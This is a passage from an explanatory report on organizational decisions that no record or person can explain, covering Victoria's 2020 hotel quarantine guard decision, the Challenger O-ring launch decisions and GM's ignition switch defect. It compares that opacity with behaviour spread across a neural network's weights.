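# Organizational decisions that no document or individual can explain

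## What it means for a decision to have no single explanation

Large organizations sometimes make decisions that nobody can explain afterwards. An investigator can collect the files, question the people who were in the room, and still be unable to say who decided or why. This can happen even when the decision did serious harm and the record is very large.

In one well-documented example, the government of the Australian state of Victoria had about 36 hours on 27 March 2020 to set up a program that would hold every traveler arriving from overseas in a hotel for 14 days. By that evening officials had settled on using private security guards, with police as back-up. In May and June COVID-19 spread from two of the hotels through people who worked there. Genomic testing linked 99 per cent of the state's second wave of infections to returned travelers in the program, and around 768 people died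 in that wave, according to ANZSOG's *Political leadership and public service management in a crisis* (2022), a case study from a school of government.

A judicial inquiry under Jennifer Coate took evidence from 96 witnesses and received more than 70,000 documents. Coate (2020) concluded in *Final Report and Recommendations* that none of the documents contained a reason, written at the time, for using private guards as the first line of enforcement. No witness claimed responsibility for the decision, and several parties described it in their submissions as an orphan.

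### One afternoon in Victoria

The COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine Inquiry did find out a good deal about how the choice came about. The chapter of its report titled *The day was measured in minutes* (2020) follows the afternoon through phone records, messages, meeting notes and a sound recording.

At 1:17 p.m. Graham Ashton, the chief commissioner of police, spoke by phone with Chris Eccles, who ran the premier's department. The inquiry inferred that Ashton left the call believing that Eccles's department had arranged for private guards at the hotels. Eccles testified that he held no view on the matter. At 2:48 an official's email described someone as "keen for police not to babysit". At about 3:00 the premier, Daniel Andrews, told reporters that police, private security and health staff would monitor the travelers. He could not later say why he had named those groups. At 4:18 Claire Febey, an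 official in the state's jobs department, sent her team a list of likely needs that included extra security at the hotels and police on call.

A meeting followed at 4:30 at the State Control Centre, the state's emergency headquarters. Partway through, the emergency management commissioner, Andrew Crisp, stepped out and telephoned Ashton. At 5:20 he texted Michael Grainger, the senior police officer in the meeting, that Ashton wanted private security first. Crisp then rejoined and asked Grainger whether this was the police preference. "Absolutely that's our preference," Grainger replied. Nobody objected, and the jobs department began engaging security firms that evening.

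Crisp, Ashton and Simon Phemister, who ran the jobs department, each treated the choice as already made by others. Crisp had just given Grainger the information he was asking Grainger to confirm, and testified that he thought somebody had already made the decision and he was only checking it. Ashton gave a similar account of a question he had asked at an earlier meeting. Phemister took the 4:30 meeting as a direction from experts with the authority to give one.

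Coate concluded that the meeting made the decision, by acquiescence. That partial explanation covers where and when the decision was made and what was said. It doesn't include anyone who compared guards with police or soldiers and judged guards the better option, and on the evidence Coate collected, no such person existed.

### Cause, reason and responsibility

People who ask why something happened often don't distinguish between three questions: what caused the outcome, what reasons people had, and who is responsible. Answering one may not answer the others.

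A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. The calls and messages of 27 March caused the hotels to have private guards. It is much harder to say whether using private guards instead of police caused the second wave. According to the inquiry's chapter *Private security* (2020), the choice had "profound impacts" on how the program worked. But police officers also go home after work, and Coate observed that any quarantine hotel, however well run, has staff who come in each day and return to their own communities.

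Reasons are what people had in mind. Ashton gave some evidence of one when he said, in a meeting just before 4:30, that keeping a static presence over a long period would be a challenge. A rationale is a reason that a person or an organization states for a decision, and it may or may not be what caused the decision. If an official had written a careful memo in April in favor of private guards, the files would have contained a rationale, but the memo could not have caused what happened in March.

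Responsibility concerns who should answer for the result, and courts can pursue it without knowing who decided. In September 2021 the state's workplace safety regulator charged the health department with 58 breaches of safety law (The New Daily, 2024). The charges concerned the danger to people working in the hotels. One allegation was that the department had failed to update written instructions about masks (WorkSafe Victoria, *Charges laid over hotel quarantine*, 2021). The regulator could bring these charges without a finding about who had picked the guards. Prosecutors abandoned the case in April 2024, after a court excluded statements that ten witnesses had given to Coate's inquiry on the department's behalf. The law barred the use of those statements in a criminal proceeding (AAP, *No punishment for hotel quarantine deaths as trial axed*), so testimony that had helped explain the program's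 failure could not be used to assign blame for it.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave the difficulty of assigning responsibility its usual name, the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson meant that this is hard in principle, even when all the facts are known.

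He thought individuals could still be responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he set out two tests: the person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Much then depends on how one describes the outcome. His example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. An investigator who asks who caused the environmental harm may find no individual who meets the tests, but is more likely to find one by asking who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Narrowing the question also works in Victoria, where the answer to "who told the meeting that police preferred private guards?" is on tape.

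Thompson also rejected a common excuse, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is often true in organizations, where one person can easily replace another. If Grainger had said nothing at 5:20, the hotels might well have got private guards anyway, since Febey's list was already in circulation and the premier had mentioned private security on television. But everyone else involved could say the same, and then nobody would have caused anything. Thompson therefore counted an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient to produce it. By that test, several people helped cause the choice of guards.

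Ignorance excuses a person only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official who arranges not to be told, in order to deny knowledge later, is still responsible. Thompson thought that some responsibility would often be left over even after each person's share was worked out, because the harm can exceed what the individuals together could fairly answer for.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The Victoria case looks like a void to observers who came to it late, but much of it is fragmentation. The police are responsible for the preference they expressed, Crisp for how he put the question, and the jobs department for the contracts. If there is a void, it is in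 the comparison of options, which nobody carried out.

### Distributed cognition

While Thompson asked who should answer for what a group does, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins asked where the group's thinking takes place. He watched teams on the bridges of U.S. Navy ships work out the ship's position as it moved. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treated such a team, together with its charts and instruments, as a single system that computes, an idea known as distributed cognition. A team can have cognitive properties that differ from those of any member, much as it can finish a calculation that no member has carried out from start to finish.

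Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, described a navigation team on a large ship that was entering harbor when an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment. The team had to do more work to get the same results, and it tried one arrangement after another in some disorder before settling on a stable new division of labor that might have pleased a designer. Hutchins argued that nobody had designed the central part of it. Each person adjusted to the demands immediately in front of him, the adjustments fitted together, and the arrangement was in place before any participant had understood it.

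Hutchins allowed that conscious reflection produced some parts of the response. His claim is about how the team divided the mental work, and it rests on close observation of one event, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The crew might have given a sensible answer if an interviewer had asked them the next day why they worked that way, since people can learn an arrangement after it exists and then describe it as a plan. Hutchins could still explain the arrangement because he had a detailed record of what each person did. A decision that no participant can explain may still have an explanation, if somebody can assemble it from the parts.

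Distributed opacity occurs when the cause of an outcome is spread over many parts, so no single part contains the explanation. In any actual case, it is hard to tell whether the opacity is real or somebody knows the explanation and has kept quiet.

### Four conditions and the evidence for each

Four conditions can leave an investigator without an explanation. This is a working classification for comparing the cases in this report. It does not come from Thompson or Hutchins and is not established in the literature.

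Hidden purpose means that somebody knew the reason for a decision and did not record or disclose it. Evidence of this could be a private message that gives the reason, a draft with the reason struck out, or testimony that contradicts what the witness wrote at the time. A missing document is weak evidence by itself, because people in a hurry write little down. In Victoria, hidden purpose cannot be fully ruled out. The inquiry had to infer what Eccles and Ashton discussed at 1:17, and it learned after its hearings had closed that it had not received some potentially significant material. By the time the witnesses testified, hundreds of people had died and nobody had anything to gain from taking responsibility for the decision. But Coate found no evidence of bad faith among public servants and accepted that Eccles was doing his best to remember. The recording of the 4:30 meeting is also more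 consistent with people passing along an assumption than with people carrying out a plan.

In cases of divided knowledge, people knew or recorded the facts needed to see the harm, but in different places, and nobody put them together. An investigator would look for the separate documents, their dates, and distribution lists showing that no one received them all. The claim would fail if a single inbox held everything. Coate's findings include some evidence of divided knowledge. Public health specialists knew by March 2020 that people without symptoms could spread the virus, while the officials who negotiated the guards' contracts had no expertise in infection control.

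A moving standard takes longer to develop. People record each step and justify it against the last accepted one, so no single step contains the whole change. The evidence for it is a series of dated approvals, each based on the one before, with a large gap between the first and the last that no approval covers. Victoria chose its guards in an afternoon, which left little time for a standard to shift this way. The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a much more likely example.

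In a group-level result, a group's procedure produces a decision that matches no member's reasoning. To show this, an investigator needs each member's view, preferably from before the decision, and a record of the procedure that combined them. Hutchins's ship comes close. The Victoria case fits only partly, because the outcome matched a preference that the police had stated aloud. But no member contributed a judgment that guards were the best choice, and the meeting's silence took the place of one.

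These conditions can occur together. A manager who suspects a defect and tells subordinates to stop sending reports about it creates divided knowledge on purpose. An investigator who found only the scattered reports would misclassify the case.

### Weights and activations

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, raises a similar difficulty. It turns input, such as text, into numbers and puts them through a long series of simple arithmetic steps to produce an output, such as the next word. The basic unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum, often after replacing any negative sum with zero. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next unless somebody trains the network further. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are called activations,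 and these change with every input.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Suppose that it receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when they differ. One unit adds the two inputs. Another adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
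|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns hold activations. The weights are the fixed numbers in the recipe, including the "minus twice", and none of them means "different". Changing the −2 to −1 makes the network output 1 for the inputs 1 and 1 as well, so it detects whether at least one input is 1. Changing the subtracted 1 to 0 also destroys the original behavior, so the −2 can't be singled out as the cause. Each number affects the behavior, which comes from how they combine.

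Large language models have billions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand. A training program compares the network's output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No step gives a particular weight a particular job, and the same weight may contribute to answers about cooking and about chemistry. One behavior can therefore depend on very many weights, each with a small effect. Researchers have to find out how many by experiment, and they have had some success in linking patterns of activations to recognizable concepts.

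This report compares how easily we can explain a harmful decision spread across an organization and a behavior spread across a neural network's weights. An investigator of an organization has documents in ordinary language and people who can describe their reasons, though they may forget or lie, and nobody can rerun 27 March 2020 with Crisp's phone switched off. A researcher with full access to a network can read every weight, record every activation, and rerun the same input after changing one number, but almost none of those numbers is labeled with its meaning. In both cases, a faithful explanation has to identify what produced the decision or behavior, so a plausible story told afterwards is not enough.

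## Challenger and the archive of the O-ring decisions

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster motors, had known for years that gas was damaging the seals in these joints. Unlike the officials in Victoria, they had repeatedly written down their reasons for going ahead with launches.

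Two long investigations reached different conclusions about those reasons. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, concluded that managers failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent about nine years on the case, disagreed about the managers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct.

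### How the joint worked

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At the launch site, workers lowered the rim of one segment, called the tang, into a U-shaped slot, called the clevis, on the segment below. These connections were called field joints. At each joint, two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick ran around the booster in grooves and closed the gap between the tang and the inner wall of the clevis. Putty on the inside shielded the O-rings from the burning fuel.

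When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first ring into the gap. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the joint. Thiokol's designers expected the pressure to push the metal surfaces together, but in a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with high-pressure water and found that the surfaces bent apart. The first ring therefore had to seal within a fraction of a second, before the gap grew, and the second ring might lose contact with the metal.

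Cold made the problem worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol's engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. The commission reported that the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

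### The record from 1977 to 1985

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and its engineers objected to the joint before the shuttle flew. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the bending would cause serious trouble.

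On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring. Nobody had expected the gas to touch the rings. The erosion remained the deepest found in a field joint on any recovered booster, but nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system.

By December 1982, new tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring could stop working as a backup once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. They moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. The written justification cited motor firings, leak tests and the good record of a similar joint on the Air Force's Titan rocket.

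Several managers still thought of the second ring as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle program at the time, testified that he had expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters, remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had."

After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle met the motor case. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. The company calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. On 30 March 1984 the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion."

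That approval changed how reviewers judged later damage. In 1981, any erosion contradicted the design. After March 1984, reviewers had a figure for how much erosion a ring could survive, and they compared new damage with that figure and with earlier flights. NASA also told Thiokol to find the cause of the erosion. Thiokol gave its final answer in August 1985, more than a year late.

The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might show the same thing, but judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable." One of the reviews at Marshall received an 18-page analysis, but the version that reached headquarters on 21 February was a single page. It gave two reasons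 for accepting the risk: the exposure to gas was brief, and there was a second ring, although NASA had formally stopped relying on the second ring two years earlier. The page referred back to the 1984 review and did not mention temperature.

Worse damage followed in April 1985, on the seventeenth flight. The first ring in one nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, and gas eroded the second ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that the limit had assumed a ring that sealed. In July he placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which meant that the problem had to be addressed before each flight. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

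Mulloy had a technical reason for continuing. Before each flight, workers pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hold the air in and hide a ring that wasn't sealing. Raising the pressure to 200 would expose a bad ring but also blow more holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the rings through those holes. Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol told the commission that they had known this.

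On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund. He warned that the same failure could happen in a field joint and would be "a catastrophe of the highest order," and he asked for a team to work only on this problem. Thiokol set one up in August. In October Robert Ebeling, the manager responsible for the motor's ignition system and final assembly, opened a report on the team's progress with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

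Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who drafted the request to close the erosion problem, said that in December Marshall had asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. When Rogers asked him why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." By 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure and that the entry was a clerical error. Because of that entry, nobody brought up the launch constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

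### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the morning of the launch was far colder than on any earlier flight. The evening before, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed it in a telephone conference, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a case study by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Thiokol recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F, the first time it had recommended against a launch.

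The testimony the commission collected gives a fairly full picture of what happened next. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

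Thiokol's people in Utah asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and the most senior, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later said he changed his mind because Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a motor was ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't.

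Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, Thiokol's senior representative, Allan McDonald, had argued with the NASA managers during the break. After the call he argued again for waiting, now also citing ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. Mulloy and Reinartz then phoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle program, and discussed the ships and the ice but didn't mention the O-rings. By the commission's figures, the joints were at 31°F when Challenger lifted off.

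### What the temperature data could have shown

During the teleconference, the managers looked only at flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear relationship with temperature, because the damage had occurred at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The commission included the flights without damage and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

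All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure, so they differed from the earlier flights in pressure as well as temperature. The commission's table of flights allows a comparison at the same pressure, because fifteen flights had all their field joints checked at 200 pounds per square inch. Damage appeared on all four of the cold ones and on two of the eleven warmer ones. If the six damaged flights had been spread at random among the fifteen, they would have included the four coldest about once in 90 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it is easier to choose a temperature cut-off that shows a strong pattern after seeing the data, but the pattern doesn't depend on the change in pressure.

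The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) later fitted statistical models to the launches before Challenger and found strong evidence that cold increased the risk of O-ring damage. To estimate the risk at 31°F, the temperature at launch, they had to extend their curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, so any exact figure is uncertain. The commission also described laboratory tests, done after the accident, in which the gap started at 0.004 inches, the average for the joint that failed. The rings didn't seal at 25°F, sealed unreliably between 40°F and 50°F, and consistently blocked all gas only at 55°F.

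All this makes the engineers' 53-degree limit look sensible, although they had chosen it only because no flight had been colder. But nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done such an analysis, so the managers had none to ignore. Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of the data anybody had gathered in one place.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan, who had earlier written a book on corporate crime, told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she had been drawn to Challenger because she believed NASA had broken its own safety rules to keep to its schedule. She ended up with the opposite view. Her evidence, as Aerossurance lists it, included the commission's report, 160 interviews conducted for the commission, 122,000 pages of NASA material and her own interviews. She called her method historical ethnography. Ethnographers usually learn how a group thinks by living with it, and Vaughan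 tried to do the same from the documents the group had left. She read the documents before interviewing people because she expected the disaster to have distorted their memories.

She studied the three most controversial alleged violations closely and concluded that each had followed NASA's rules. Outsiders could misread records such as the waivers. A waiver at NASA was a formal procedure in which engineers explained why a part that didn't meet a requirement was still acceptable, and officials signed the explanation. To the commissioners, however, "waiving" a requirement sounded like ignoring it. The 1983 waiver had a written rationale and signatures at two levels of management, so it was unlikely to be an attempt to hide anything.

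Vaughan found that decisions about the joint repeatedly followed the same five steps: engineers saw a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged that the risk had risen, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The response to the tenth flight fits this pattern well, with its problem report, its 0.090-inch calculation and the approval of 30 March. The next flight's safe return became evidence for the next review.

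She called the result the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own expectations as acceptable. She gave three causes and thought none was sufficient alone.

One was the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers closest to the boosters, who came to share the belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. Another was what she called the culture of production. Schedules and budgets were tight throughout NASA, and engineers as well as managers considered it normal to give up some safety margin to save money or time. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own investigation, also found that NASA's drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure.

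The third cause was structural secrecy. Division of labor, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from seeing what others know, even when no one is hiding it. The boosters went through up to five successive briefings at Marshall before the final one at headquarters, and information could be lost at each one. Aldrich's testimony to the commission described two ordinary obstacles. The booster project didn't classify erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about it reached his office. He also missed the clue in the funding for new motor casings to test the joints, because Marshall and headquarters handled it directly between themselves.

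### The case against Vaughan

The commission judged the managers more harshly. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers at both organizations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reviews to Russian roulette, because each safe return led people to lower their standards a little.

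Feynman also reported, in an appendix, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with a culture that everyone at NASA shared. But the estimates were for the whole shuttle, so they don't show what the booster engineers thought about this joint.

Boisjoly's memo is more direct evidence, since it concerns the right part and predates the accident by six months. By late 1985 Ebeling was also telling colleagues that Thiokol shouldn't ship any more motors until it had fixed the seals. But both men's testimony partly supports Vaughan. Boisjoly said he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal conditions, because tests showed the second ring could seal in the first 170 milliseconds. His memo asked for a team to fix the joint and didn't ask NASA to stop flying. Ebeling had raised his concern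 but, he admitted, "not to the right people."

McDonald's evidence is harder to fit into an account of people following rules. During the break in the teleconference, he told the NASA managers that, as he understood it, the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside that limit. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which would stay at about 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a mass of fuel would barely cool even in air at 100 below zero. He also brought the teleconference to the commission's attention, and his later book, according to Aerossurance, describes untruthful behavior by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the disaster. If he is right, some people had something to hide by then, but that doesn't show they had expected the joint to fail.

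The handling of the July 1985 launch constraint also weakens Vaughan's claim about the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the commission found that Marshall broke this requirement by not reporting this one. Under Marshall's own guidance, a constraint should stay in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it wouldn't happen on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test, based on whether the latest damage fell within past experience. Waiving a constraint may have been normal procedure, but Marshall didn't follow all of that procedure in this case.

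In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Vaughan replied to the Russian roulette charge that the engineers and managers had engineering analysis as well as safe returns to convince them. She also thought that blaming managers distracted people from the engineers' role. She told Davies that working engineers were under-represented at the hearings, and that the commission and the press had mostly ignored Leon Ray, who knew more about the joint than almost anyone at NASA.

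Her reply works better for 1984 than for 1985. In 1984 reviewers had a calculation and a laboratory test that agreed, though the margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches was thin. The nozzle joint exceeded the calculated limit in April 1985, but the managers kept relying on the same kind of analysis for the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, raised this with Mulloy. He answered that the higher leak-check pressure guaranteed a first ring capable of sealing, but the higher pressure did not address the effect of cold.

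### Which of the four conditions fits

The standard for the O-ring joints loosened between 1981 and 1985. The design allowed no erosion, the 1984 review allowed some, and by 1985 reviewers were accepting gas leaks past the first ring. Each approval had a date, a signature and a rationale that referred to earlier tests or flights. No single approval covered the whole change, from requiring that gas never touch the joint to launching in freezing weather with a backup ring that might not seal.

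Divided knowledge explains the night before the launch better than it explains the preceding months. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official at the top of the launch chain, all told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, and Thomas said he wouldn't have launched if he had. But in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had given headquarters a full history of the O-ring erosion, which the commission judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The officials who received it had the main facts together in one briefing, along with a recommendation that it was safe to keep flying.

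The knowledge was also divided partly by choice. Reinartz confirmed to a commissioner that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. Victoria's inquiry never found a named person who had made an identifiable decision. Hidden purpose would require someone who expected the joint to fail and wanted to launch anyway, and neither the commission nor Vaughan reported finding such a person. A group-level result also fits poorly, because the four Thiokol managers who settled the question themselves reached the conclusion that the company then sent to NASA.

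The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 suggests that the trouble did not come only from Mulloy, Reinartz and Mason. By 1996, Vaughan noted in her book, few of the top administrators who had lived through the Challenger accident were still at NASA. A piece of insulating foam fell off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven crew members. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the Columbia accident, and that its findings echoed those on Challenger.

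## The General Motors ignition switch and the internal investigation

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 700,000 small cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the airbags. By March the recall covered more than 2 million cars. GM engineers had known since before the first of these cars went on sale in 2002 that the switch turned too easily.

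GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. He wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees," but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable," according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. Some GM employees did come to understand the danger, whereas the investigators of the Challenger launch had found nobody who expected the joint to fail. In 2015 GM admitted that these employees had kept the danger from the regulator for about 20 months.

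By then GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch may have kept the front airbags from deploying. Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the switch.

### How the switch disabled the airbags

A small spring-loaded pin inside the switch, called the detent plunger, held the key in the Run position. GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimeters to move the key from Run to Accessory. A weight of about 1.5 kilograms hanging one centimeter from the center of the lock would produce that much. Tests in February 2002 measured values as low as 9.5 newton-centimeters, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014).

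A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition key by accident. The slot in the key's head made this easier than a hole would have, because the ring could slide to one end and pull with more leverage. When the key slipped to Accessory, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the airbags might not deploy in a crash.

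The switch felt loose partly because GM was trying to please customers. A GM switch engineer testified in a 2013 deposition that drivers had complained that the company's older switches felt cheap and took too much effort to turn, so it set out to make smoother ones (*How GM's ignition switch redesign went wrong*, The Christian Science Monitor).

### The approval in 2002

In its 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM accepted a statement of facts, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that traces the defect from the design of the switch to the recall. According to the statement, early versions of the switch repeatedly scored "Not OK" in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. The supplier warned GM's switch engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, that meeting the specification could strain other parts of the switch, delay production and raise costs. DeGiorgio replied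 that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to "maintain present course," although the detent was still too soft. The switch went into the Saturn Ion in 2002, and he recommended it for the Chevrolet Cobalt as well.

According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2014), no one else at GM had to review his decision, and he didn't tell management about it. He wrongly believed that the low torque wouldn't affect how the switch performed, and he feared that more changes would cause new electrical problems. So this decision had an author and a reason written down at the time, neither of which Coate had found in Victoria.

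It is less clear why the shorter of two plunger designs from 2001 went into production. The longer, safer design was close to the one GM adopted in 2006. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that Valukas's team had cited no documents and interviewed nobody about the choice.

### Why engineers treated the stall as an inconvenience

Employees, journalists and customers who drove early Ions and Cobalts reported that the engines cut out. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into the problem. Its engineers classed it as a customer satisfaction issue, a label that Valukas thought had lowered the urgency, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). They reasoned that a driver whose engine had stopped could still steer to the side of the road.

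The rules GM followed depended on how it labeled the problem. It had to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within five working days of identifying it. If the problem was only a nuisance, engineers could consider whether a repair was worth the money, and they rejected the proposed repairs because none represented "an acceptable business case." A better switch would have cost less than a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 to retool production lines, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), an analysis of GM's engineering documents.

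One of the committees had members from across the vehicle's systems, so that somebody would notice if a fault in one part affected another. Valukas (2014) recorded in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that on 1 March 2005 this committee received a presentation with two "Best Solutions," neither of which improved the switch itself. The engineers closed the inquiry that month without acting. In a second inquiry, they agreed to replace the slot in the key with a hole, then dropped the idea.

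None of them seems to have realized that the slipping key also switched off the airbags. Yet other GM employees had understood since at least 2001 that the airbag module would shut down if the switch moved to Accessory or Off. Psychologists have reproduced this kind of failure to combine knowledge in hidden-profile experiments, which give each member of a group different facts.

Divided knowledge doesn't explain everything the engineers decided. The performance manager for the Cobalt, who also didn't know about the airbags, argued at the time that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was a safety problem in itself, and that GM should fix it whatever the cost. His argument was sufficient for calling the stall a safety issue, but his colleagues rejected it.

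The label also affected how GM later described its conduct. In 2014 its chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*). The engineers did weigh a repair against its cost, but they had already decided the problem was not about safety, so they would not have seen this as trading away safety.

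In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn it off. GM told the press it did not consider this a safety issue. Later that year the company sent dealers a bulletin about the problem. A February notice had used the word "stall," but a senior manager in Product Investigations, the group responsible for problems in cars already on the road, kept it out of the new bulletin. He knew customers would describe the problem as stalling, but he wanted to avoid NHTSA's attention, so a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. The bulletin offered an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole, and by 2014 only about 430 customers had received one.

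The missing word is evidence that in 2005 the manager was hiding a stalling problem from the regulator, NHTSA. There is no sign that he knew about the airbags, and NHTSA had agreed with GM that stalls were not always safety defects.

### A new switch with the old number

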